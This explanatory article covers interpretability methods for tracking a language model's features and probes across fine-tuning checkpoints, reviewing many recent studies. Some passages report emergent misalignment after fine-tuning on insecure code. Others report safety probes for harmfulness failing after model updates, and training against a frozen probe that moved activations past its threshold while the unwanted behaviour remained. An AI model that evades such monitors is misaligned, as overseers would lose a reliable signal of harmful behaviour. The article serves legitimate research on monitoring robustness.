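# Tracking a model's internals across fine-tuning checkpoints

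## What fine-tuning changes, and why look between the endpoints

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, teach a model a speciality such as coding, or change how it answers. Each training step makes a small change to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error on a batch of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step.

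Most research on what fine-tuning does inside a model uses an endpoint comparison, which examines the model only before and after fine-tuning. The alternative is to save checkpoints during fine-tuning and take the same measurement on each one. The resulting sequence of values is the measurement's trajectory.

Fine-tuning comes in several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Developers often use these methods in sequence. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models that goes through all three in that order.

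Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. The rank, which is the inner dimension B and A share, limits how complex this correction can be. The choice of method can affect how the model's internals change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA moved its internal state towards a direction associated with a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Comparing the first and last checkpoints of each run is enough to show this difference.

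### Activations, features and circuits

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers that it computes on the way are its activations. The most studied of these form the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. For layer ℓ:

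h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) is the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and m(ℓ) is the output of the MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to it.

A feature is a concept or pattern that a model represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction φ in activation space and measure its strength on a token as the dot product φ·h, where h is the model's activation vector at that token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this picture as a useful approximation, since models represent some concepts in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more features than its activation vectors have dimensions by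 giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one by one works poorly.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations for examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit weights w and a threshold b so that the sign of w·h + b predicts the label, where h is the activation vector. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can recover the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Whether the model uses it depends on the readout, the later computation that extracts a feature from the activations. Fine-tuning can change the readout while leaving the feature largely unchanged.

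In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not, and fine-tuning lowered the answers' sensitivity (d′, a measure of how well they tell the classes apart) by 0.34 on average. Comparing the base and final models reveals this drop, but placing it in SFT required checkpoints from the intermediate stages, which existed for two of the models. The result partly fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view that fine-tuning adds little knowledge and mainly teaches a model how to respond.

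A probe finds only what its maker thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels: it rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E and D are matrices, and b and c are offset vectors. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is its strength. The list z is several times longer than h, and training minimises

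‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without making z any sparser. Two SAEs with different random starting points can learn substantially different features, as Barez and colleagues note, and an SAE trained at an early checkpoint fits a later one less well. One response to the second problem is to use crosscoders, which share one set of features across checkpoints but keep a separate decoder for each.

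A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that works with a head in an earlier layer to continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the input, the induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling its parts, or by copying activations into them from another input, and checking whether the behaviour changes.

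### What two checkpoints cannot determine

Take any of these measurements, such as the strength of a feature on a fixed set of prompts, and write its values at successive checkpoints as m₀, m₁, …, mₙ. The endpoint comparison yields mₙ − m₀, which is the sum of all the changes between neighbouring checkpoints:

mₙ − m₀ = (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁)

Infinitely many sequences of changes add up to the same total, so we can't tell from the total in what order features changed or how fast. We also can't see a rise that a later fall cancels. The invented numbers below show three features during a short run that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

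| Feature | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat layout | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.70 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.80 | +0.70 |
| Echoing the question | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Chat layout changed first, refusal jumped between steps 200 and 300, and echoing rose by 0.60 and then fell by 0.60. The last column shows only the net change, which is the same for chat layout and refusal and zero for echoing. An SAE trained only on the two endpoint models might not contain a direction for echoing. Echoing collapsed in the same interval in which refusal rose, so perhaps one displaced the other, but this would need to be tested because the timing alone is not enough to show it.

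Averaging the weights of the two endpoint models does not recover the intermediate checkpoints either, since the straight line between two sets of weights is only one of many paths. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Lubana and others in which a curved path of low error joined two trained networks, while the straight line between them crossed a region of high error.

In real models, a component's contribution can come and go during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) follows small two-layer transformers, trained from scratch, as they learn to pick the right label from examples in their input. At the end of training, cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Making the same cut at earlier checkpoints shows that this direct connection had helped reduce the error.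 Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed that contribution.

Comparing only the endpoints also makes it hard to tell a new feature from an old one that has drifted. Feature drift is a change across checkpoints in a feature's direction, its strength, or the inputs on which it is active. If a direction rotates far enough during fine-tuning, a dictionary method can list the old direction as lost and the rotated one as a new feature. Barez and colleagues say that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish this from the addition of a new feature. Closely spaced checkpoints should help, because the direction rotates only a little from one to the next, but they still miss any change that appears and reverses between two neighbouring checkpoints.

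### From pretraining suites to fine-tuning runs

The habit of looking between the endpoints comes from research on pretraining. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers over the course of training, with dozens of saved copies of each architecture. It measured in-context learning, the ability to predict better as more text becomes available, by subtracting the error at the 50th token from the error at the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short early window, a concentrated change that researchers call a phase change. Induction heads formed in the same window. Only the intermediate checkpoints show this shared timing, because the finished model already has both the heads and the ability. When the team altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the ability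 also appeared earlier. Their evidence is causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later tested a small model by tracking 19 quantities that summarise the network. It found that training only the three that make up an induction head produces much the same drop in error.

Few outsiders could do this kind of work at the time, because developers rarely published intermediate checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists the fewest checkpoints available for any model in each of the common public families: one for GPT-2, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. The Pythia suite offered 154 for each of its 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand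 steps. They trained all the models on their data in the same order, so a researcher can link any checkpoint to the exact text that preceded it. An early study of the suite found that in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Finding when the correlation began required intermediate checkpoints, because the last one shows only that it exists.

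Pythia became the standard model to study. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained a series of SAEs along its checkpoints. They found that most features form gradually, and that their directions keep moving after their meaning has settled. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown either result. By 2025 the approach was known as developmental interpretability. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares it to embryology and the study of finished models to anatomy.

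Checkpoint studies of fine-tuning came later, as public checkpoints began to cover it. Ettinger and colleagues argue for releasing a model's whole "model flow" rather than its endpoint alone, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) likewise announces checkpoints from the SFT, DPO and RL stages. With one checkpoint per stage, researchers can tell which stage a change occurred in, as in Laubrock's study, but not how it developed within that stage. Finer series now exist too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows ten SAE features linked to the reward, plus five controls, through seven successive intervals of a run, where two checkpoints would have given only one, and finds close agreement between predicted and observed changes in each interval.

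Results from pretraining may not carry over to fine-tuning, because pretraining starts from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many features. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found that the rate at which new features appear in two Pythia models falls about fortyfold within the first 1% of pretraining. Fine-tuning begins long after that, so one would expect existing features to grow, shrink and change direction more often than new ones appear.

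### Whether the middle is worth the trouble

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for studying training itself in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They object to a habit they call "fix it in post", in which developers patch a fault in a finished model with more training or filters without asking why the fault arose. They argue that an explanation of the training process covers every model the process produces, rather than the single set of weights covered by an explanation of one finished model. Understanding the process should also, they argue, let developers predict outcomes early, correct a run during training, and eventually design training for the properties they want.

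One of the position paper's examples concerns neurons that respond to a single class of output. These neurons seemed useful for interpretability until researchers found that they harm performance, and later work traced them to early training. Studying the finished network could reveal the neurons and the harm, but not their origin. Another example gives less reason to study checkpoints after training ends. Partly trained checkpoints of a large model are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which passages the large model will memorise, and the paper infers that trajectories hold information which endpoint comparisons miss. That is a good reason to monitor a run in progress, but once the run is over, anyone can test the final model's memory directly. Most of the paper's evidence also comes from pretraining, and it discusses fine-tuning mainly as a way to fix problems afterwards.

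There is a solid case for comparing only the endpoints. The final weights completely determine what the model computes from a given input, so someone who only wants to know what the model will do gains nothing, in principle, from its training history. Comparing endpoints also means storing and analysing two models instead of dozens, and it often works. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning and finds that only 7–27% of SAE features shift at all, with a small fraction of them accounting for most of the total change. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation grew stronger, and features for refusal grew weaker. This comparison was enough to select about 30 candidate features per model for causal tests. The title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) states a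 similar result.

In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues answer the related objections that engineering by trial and error is enough and that safety work cannot wait for theory. They grant that quick fixes are often necessary. Their reply, which concerns the next model more than the present one, is that without a theory of training nobody can anticipate failures or count on a fix to work elsewhere.

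A model's training history can nonetheless help in studying the finished model, by showing which features to test together. Stecher and colleagues sorted features of similar breadth by whether they had persisted through pretraining, then disabled each group in the final model. In the larger of their two models, disabling 49 persistent features raised the prediction error by 0.52 nats (the usual unit for this error), against 0.14 for a matched group with shorter histories. In the smaller model the figures were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping error bars. The usual test, which disables one feature at a time, had missed the importance of the persistent features in the final model, and the last checkpoint alone gave no way to form the groups. However, in the larger model, disabling a set of narrow features that should have mattered least raised the error by 0.24 nats, more than disabling the short-lived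 group did.

For a developer with a week to examine a finished model, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning is the sensible place to start. That comparison is not enough to determine which stage or data produced a change, whether one change preceded another, or when someone should have stopped the run.

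## Following one property with a probe

The simplest measurement to repeat at every checkpoint is a probe for one property, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Fitting a probe takes a few hundred labelled prompts, and using it takes one pass through the model and a dot product. By the second checkpoint, fine-tuning has changed the activations, so a researcher has to keep the old probe, fit a new one, or map the new activations back onto the old ones. These choices can produce three different trajectories for the property from the same run.

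### Building the probe

Researchers usually take a probe's activations from the residual stream at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the last few. The quickest way to fit the probe is the difference of means. It takes the average activation μ₊ over the harmful prompts and the average μ₋ over the harmless ones, and uses the direction from one to the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

s(h) = w·h + b, where b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2

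The offset b places a score of zero halfway between the two averages, so a positive score counts as harmful.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(h))), and searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The sum is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because activations often have thousands of dimensions and the researcher may have only a few hundred prompts.

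Logistic regression often classifies better, because it can discount directions in which activations vary a lot within each class. But its weights also depend on λ and on the sample of prompts, so two logistic probes can point in different directions even if the classes haven't moved. This makes the difference of means easier to interpret for measuring how far a direction has rotated.

### Frozen, refitted and realigned probes

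Let h₀(x) be a layer's activation for prompt x before fine-tuning, and hₜ(x) the same layer's activation for x at checkpoint t.

A frozen probe keeps the weights w₀ and offset b₀ from the first checkpoint and uses them to score hₜ(x). Its performance can fall because the model no longer separates the two kinds of prompt, or because it separates them along a different direction or around a different midpoint. The probe's performance across checkpoints therefore reflects both lost information and changes in how the model represents that information.

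Refitting the probe at each checkpoint lets it adjust to changes in the representation. High accuracy then shows only that a linear classifier can still decode the property. The new probe may rely on a different feature that predicts the same labels. Researchers can reuse labels that describe the prompts, but at each checkpoint they have to collect new labels for the model's behaviour, such as whether it answered correctly.

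A realigned probe keeps the old weights but first maps the new activations back towards the old ones. Researchers run the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints and fit an affine map, which is a matrix A plus an offset c, by minimising

Σ ‖A hₜ(xᵢ) + c − h₀(xᵢ)‖²

The realigned score is then w₀·(A hₜ(x) + c) + b₀. If A and c are fitted by ordinary least squares, this is the best linear prediction of the old probe's score on the same prompt at the first checkpoint, given the new activations. Someone with only one probe can therefore skip the full map and regress the old scores directly on the new activations. With 4,096-dimensional activations, this means fitting 4,097 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

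The result is a linear probe on the new activations, so if it works, the property is still linearly decodable. If it fails, the choice of prompts may be the reason. For example, a set with no harmful requests gives the regression little information about the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A shift that leaves the AUC unchanged

The usual summary of a probe's performance is the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Suppose that harmful prompts score 2 on average and harmless ones −2, that both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the threshold is 0. The difference between a harmful and a harmless score then has mean 4 and standard deviation √2, which gives

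AUC = Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Recall, the share of harmful prompts above the threshold, is Φ(2), or about 98%. Now suppose that fine-tuning lowers every score by 3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful prompts | 2 | −1 |
| Average score, harmless prompts | −2 | −5 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Recall at threshold 0 | 98% | 16% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 2.3% | almost none |
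| Threshold halfway between the classes | 0 | −3 |

A plot would show recall collapsing while the AUC stayed flat. The model has lost no information, and moving the threshold to −3 restores the original performance. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same effect in six fine-tuned models. Frozen probes for harmful prompts kept an AUC of 0.75 to 0.995, but in 49 of 72 cases the old threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which training a model to lower a frozen probe's score moved the model's activations across the threshold while the unwanted behaviour remained. The first and last checkpoints are enough to reveal both effects if the researcher looks at more than the AUC.

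Plotting four curves together separates most of the possible explanations:

| Frozen AUC | Recall at old threshold | Realigned AUC | Refitted AUC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Little change along the probe's direction |
| Steady | Falls | Steady | Steady | All scores shifted, so the threshold needs resetting |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady | The representation moved but kept the information |
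| Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady | The new probe uses a different cue, or the map had too little data |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | The property is no longer linearly decodable |

### Probes that survived distillation

Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction between the two classes. If the classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction turns by θ, the distance between them along the old probe is multiplied by cos θ. In the example above, a 30° rotation would reduce the distance from 4 to 3.46 and the AUC from 0.998 to 0.993. Even a 60° rotation would leave an AUC of 0.92.

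Tsatsos (2026) tested this on real models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos fitted a logistic probe for unsafe prompts on each of four base models and applied it, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation (fine-tuning on text from a stronger model, here 800,000 examples). The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

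| Base model | AUC on base | Change after distillation | Rotation | Change after instruction tuning | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

On a second set of prompts, from the benchmark OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The uncertainty intervals on XSTest include losses of up to about 0.045, so the probes may have got slightly worse. After distillation, the frozen probes still kept 88–98% of the separation that a new probe could achieve, more than the 82–86% that the cosine formula predicts. Part of the rotation may have been in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

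These angles depend on how the coordinates are scaled, because a few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and dominate a raw comparison. For the smallest model, the raw cosine between the old and new directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave stable values near 0.82. Using the same divisors at every checkpoint keeps the angles comparable across a run.

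The study compares only endpoints. It shows that the probes worked on the finished models, but not whether any probe failed partway through distillation and then recovered, or when the rotation happened.

### Probes that failed within 1,500 steps

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), frozen probes did much worse, performing near chance for all three random seeds after 1,500 further training steps. The model seems to be one of the paper's small test transformers, which have eight layers and 256-dimensional activations and are trained on short stories built from a template. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored the probes' original performance, so the model still held the information. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, and recovering nearly all of it also required distorting the space along roughly 16 to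 64 directions.

The same repair worked between models trained from different random seeds, which share no checkpoints. Successful realignment therefore shows that two models store the same information in linearly related forms, but not that one feature persisted from the first checkpoint to the second. The models at steps 0 and 1,500 were enough to reveal the failure and the repair, but following a feature from one to the other would require checkpoints in between.

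In another experiment, Dingeto started with a version of Pythia-160M whose extra training had made 64 common words in the preceding text unusually easy to decode, then fine-tuned it on ordinary text without that extra objective. For one group of these words, the AUC of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.983 to 0.827 after 250 steps and to 0.789 after 2,000. A model that never had the extra training stayed at about 0.77. Four-fifths of the drop happened in the first eighth of the run, which a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would not show.

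### Frozen and refitted probes in one run

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) applied both kinds of probe to the public checkpoints from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, and the probe had to decode which task belonged to one of them. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for the refitted probe.

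Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing 0.072 of the frozen probe's loss to missing information and the remaining 0.078 to movement, because a refitted probe can also get worse when the information is still present but harder to decode linearly. A second measurement with refitted probes on the same run found no clear trend, so the size of the refitted probe's decline is also uncertain. Both totals can be calculated from the first and last checkpoints alone, but the intermediate ones show that the frozen probe got worse at every sampled checkpoint, so replacing it once, at any point, would not have solved the problem.

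Decodability can also improve. In OLMo 2 7B, the accuracy of the same kind of probe rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during supervised fine-tuning, then hardly changed through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown at which stage the rise occurred.

### Why some probes survive and others fail

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Tsatsos found that the AUC barely changed, but the threshold transferred less well. The probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless before distillation, and 38–68% afterwards. A probe can therefore rank prompts reliably even when its threshold produces many false positives. Dingeto's probes also had a harder task, since the stories draw each detail from a list of up to 20 values. A shift in the model's internals that leaves two broad classes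 separable could easily mix up 20 similar ones.

The amount of training also matters, but measuring how far the activations have moved is more informative than counting steps or examples. The 1,500 steps that broke the small model's probes were a lot for a model of that size, since other training runs on such models in the same paper last only 3,000 steps. Distillation on 800,000 examples did much less damage to probes in larger models. In a preliminary test by Tsatsos, activations had hardly moved in checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the four base models with reinforcement learning alone. Their cosine similarity with the base model's activations was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79–0.96 for the distilled models.

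Scale might help because undirected movement should disturb a probe less in a wider model. A random direction has a typical cosine with a given probe of about 1/16 in 256 dimensions and 1/64 in 4,096. Fine-tuning doesn't move activations at random, though, and the evidence is mixed. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for truth on two unmodified models and applied them to statements about whether real and fictional things exist. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents designed to change their beliefs, and then on chat transcripts. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 and then recovered to 0.75. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it went from 0.84 to 0.82 to 0.80.

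The larger model looks more stable, but it comes from a different family, so its size may not be the reason. Its gap between the probe's average output for real and made-up entities still shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points after the first stage. In the smaller model, comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the drop to 0.65.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the property matters. Duan fitted probes for four properties at six layers of two instruction-tuned models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. The resulting 2,520 measurements compare the models only before and after each update. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, did little harm. After LoRA fine-tuning, the median change in AUC was only −0.037, but 43% of the probes lost at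 least 0.05 and 14% ended below 0.70.

Across all updates, 57% of the measurements for private information fell by at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. The refusal probe, which separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, stayed fairly stable even after fine-tuning aimed at refusal, so training a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe for it. Duan suggests that private information is more fragile because it depends on fine details of the text, which may lie along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily shifts.

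Most of this damage occurred because the model's representation of the property had moved. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. In another set of tests, realignment without labels repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC, but many probes did much better. Realigned probes for private information reached an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

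None of this fully explains why Duan's harmfulness probes often failed after LoRA while Tsatsos's survived much heavier training. Layer choice doesn't explain the difference, since a difference-of-means probe in the distillation study lost at most 0.03 at any layer. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of plain text, whereas Duan used only the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, and a single token's activations may be more sensitive to fine-tuning. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time, so testing a frozen probe at several checkpoints of one's own run is safer than assuming that either result will carry over.

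### Carrying a probe forward through pretraining

A probe trained on one checkpoint can keep working on later ones, even though Xu and colleagues found that feature directions keep moving during pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer benchmark questions correctly, then tested them on later checkpoints. A probe from step 200,000 of Olmo 3 7B had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint, 0.751 on the last one, and at least 0.73 in between. The first and last scores alone would have shown that the probe still worked at the end, but would not have ruled out a temporary failure.

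In Apertus-8B, a second open model, a probe trained on the step-400,000 checkpoint scored 0.743 on the last checkpoint. A new probe trained on the last checkpoint scored 0.786, about 0.04 higher.

The successful design is a small transformer, not a linear probe, and it takes in hidden states from many layers. Linear probes averaged only 0.58 on the checkpoint they were trained on, which leaves little performance to transfer. A third design, which trains a LoRA adapter as the probe, fell from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 at the end of training.

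A probe can also transfer well by learning which questions are hard, since hard questions tend to stay hard throughout training. One of Liu and colleagues' tests gives some reason to suspect this. When they added noise to the weights of an Olmo checkpoint, the model's actual score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, while the probe's prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The probe's AUC hardly changed, going from 0.789 to 0.760, so it still ranked the questions well even though it missed most of the drop in the model's score. To follow a model's ability over time, a researcher needs the predicted score to be accurate as well as the ranking.

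### Controls

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier shows how much of the probe's performance requires the model. Tsatsos trained a logistic regression on short sequences of characters from the same prompts. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878–0.931. On OR-Bench its AUC was 0.640 and the probes' were 0.669–0.840, so one model's probe did only slightly better. If the prompts stay the same across checkpoints, so does the text-only score, which means it can't explain a change in the probe's score. But if a refitted probe's score stays flat near the text-only score, it may only show that the activations still record which words were in the prompt.

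One can judge whether a rotation is unusual by measuring how far unrelated directions rotate in the same run. Tsatsos built 38 unrelated directions by the difference of means, using labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", whether it is longer than the median, and arbitrary divisions of the prompt types. After distillation, these directions rotated about as far as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in all four families. A 30° rotation of the safety direction is therefore no evidence that distillation specifically changed how the model represents harmful requests.

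Realignment needs its own control, because a flexible map can fit almost anything. Duan refitted the map after shuffling which old activation was paired with which new one, and also tried random rotations. Both made the probes much worse, so the correct pairing was essential. Shuffling has to move each activation far enough that it isn't paired with one from the same document. In a similar control for a different probe, Dingeto shifted the data by one row, and the probe still scored above chance because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Shifting by half the dataset fixed this.

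Finally, a frozen probe can fail even when the weights haven't changed. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for labels of online comments, such as "toxicity" and "insult", on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. The probes' F₁ scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.77–0.83 under the original instructions but 0.16–0.73 under optimised prompts. Retraining the probes brought the scores back to 0.74–0.80. Movement caused by fine-tuning would produce the same drop and recovery. Padding the prompt to the same length as the optimised ones, without optimising it for the task, also made the probes transfer worse.

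Prompts therefore have to be identical, token for token, at every checkpoint. This is easy to get wrong when fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant, because the final model is normally used with a chat template that the base model has never seen. If the template has to change, researchers can run one checkpoint with both formats and measure how much the frozen probe's performance falls. A similar drop between two checkpoints with different formats would then be weak evidence of an effect from fine-tuning.

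## Tracking many features with one fixed dictionary

A probe follows one property, while an SAE can follow thousands of features at once, but only if feature 500 at one checkpoint is the same feature as feature 500 at the next. Separately trained SAEs don't have this correspondence. The simplest solution is to use one SAE, with fixed weights, for every checkpoint.

### Why feature numbers do not carry over

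The order of the features in an SAE is arbitrary. If Π is a matrix that reorders the entries of z, then

D z = (D Πᵀ)(Π z)

Reordering an SAE's features and its decoder's columns together changes neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity penalty. Each feature's index depends on the SAE's random starting weights.

Matching features by direction instead of by number still leaves many features unmatched. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. Someone who trained one SAE before fine-tuning and another after it could therefore conclude that most features had disappeared, even if the model hadn't changed.

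The unmatched features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that recur across seeds carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction, while the rest mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Models with massive activations are an exception. In these models, a few extremely large values put most of the variance along one direction, and each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different set of features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) took the 50 GPT-2 features whose removal did the most damage and found no match in a second SAE for 47 of them, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

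An older endpoint comparison shows how this can mislead. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, trained SAEs on BERT's activations before and after fine-tuning, then compared what each feature number responded to. In layer 3, features for prepositions and articles were replaced by features for words like "plot" and "director" after training on film reviews. Without first matching the features, we can't tell how much of this change came from fine-tuning and how much from the two SAEs numbering their features differently.

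One approach is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and match their features afterwards. Stecher and colleagues did this for pretraining, pairing features one to one so that their activations on the same text correlated as strongly as possible, and accepting pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. But the cutoff affects the results, because a feature that correlates at 0.49 with its successor is counted as having disappeared, while at 0.51 it would be counted as persisting.

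### Two ways to fix the dictionary

One approach is to train an SAE on the model before fine-tuning, freeze the SAE, and use it to encode activations from every later checkpoint. Researchers can often download a suitable SAE with descriptions of its features, and they can apply it to each checkpoint as soon as that checkpoint is saved. But the SAE's dictionary has no direction for anything that only the fine-tuned model represents, so a new feature will show up as a strange mixture of old ones or end up in the reconstruction error.

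The other design trains one SAE after the run ends, using activations pooled from all the checkpoints. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this Fixed-SAE Track. A pooled dictionary can include directions that appear only late in training, but it may still miss brief ones. A feature present at one of 13 checkpoints occurs in at most 8% of the data, so learning it reduces the SAE's average error only a little.

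Neither design works if the models are too different. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied dictionaries to Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's output into scores for the next token. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. Fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than pretraining does, so a fixed dictionary is reasonable to try. SAE-Track and crosscoders avoid assuming that one dictionary fits every checkpoint by letting the dictionary change.

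### Mean activation, firing rate and drift

Let zᵢf(t) be the strength of feature f on example i at checkpoint t. For N examples, the basic measurements are:

Mean activation: a_f(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢf(t)

Firing rate: r_f(t) = the share of examples with zᵢf(t) > 0

Drift: Δ_f(t) = a_f(t) − a_f(0)

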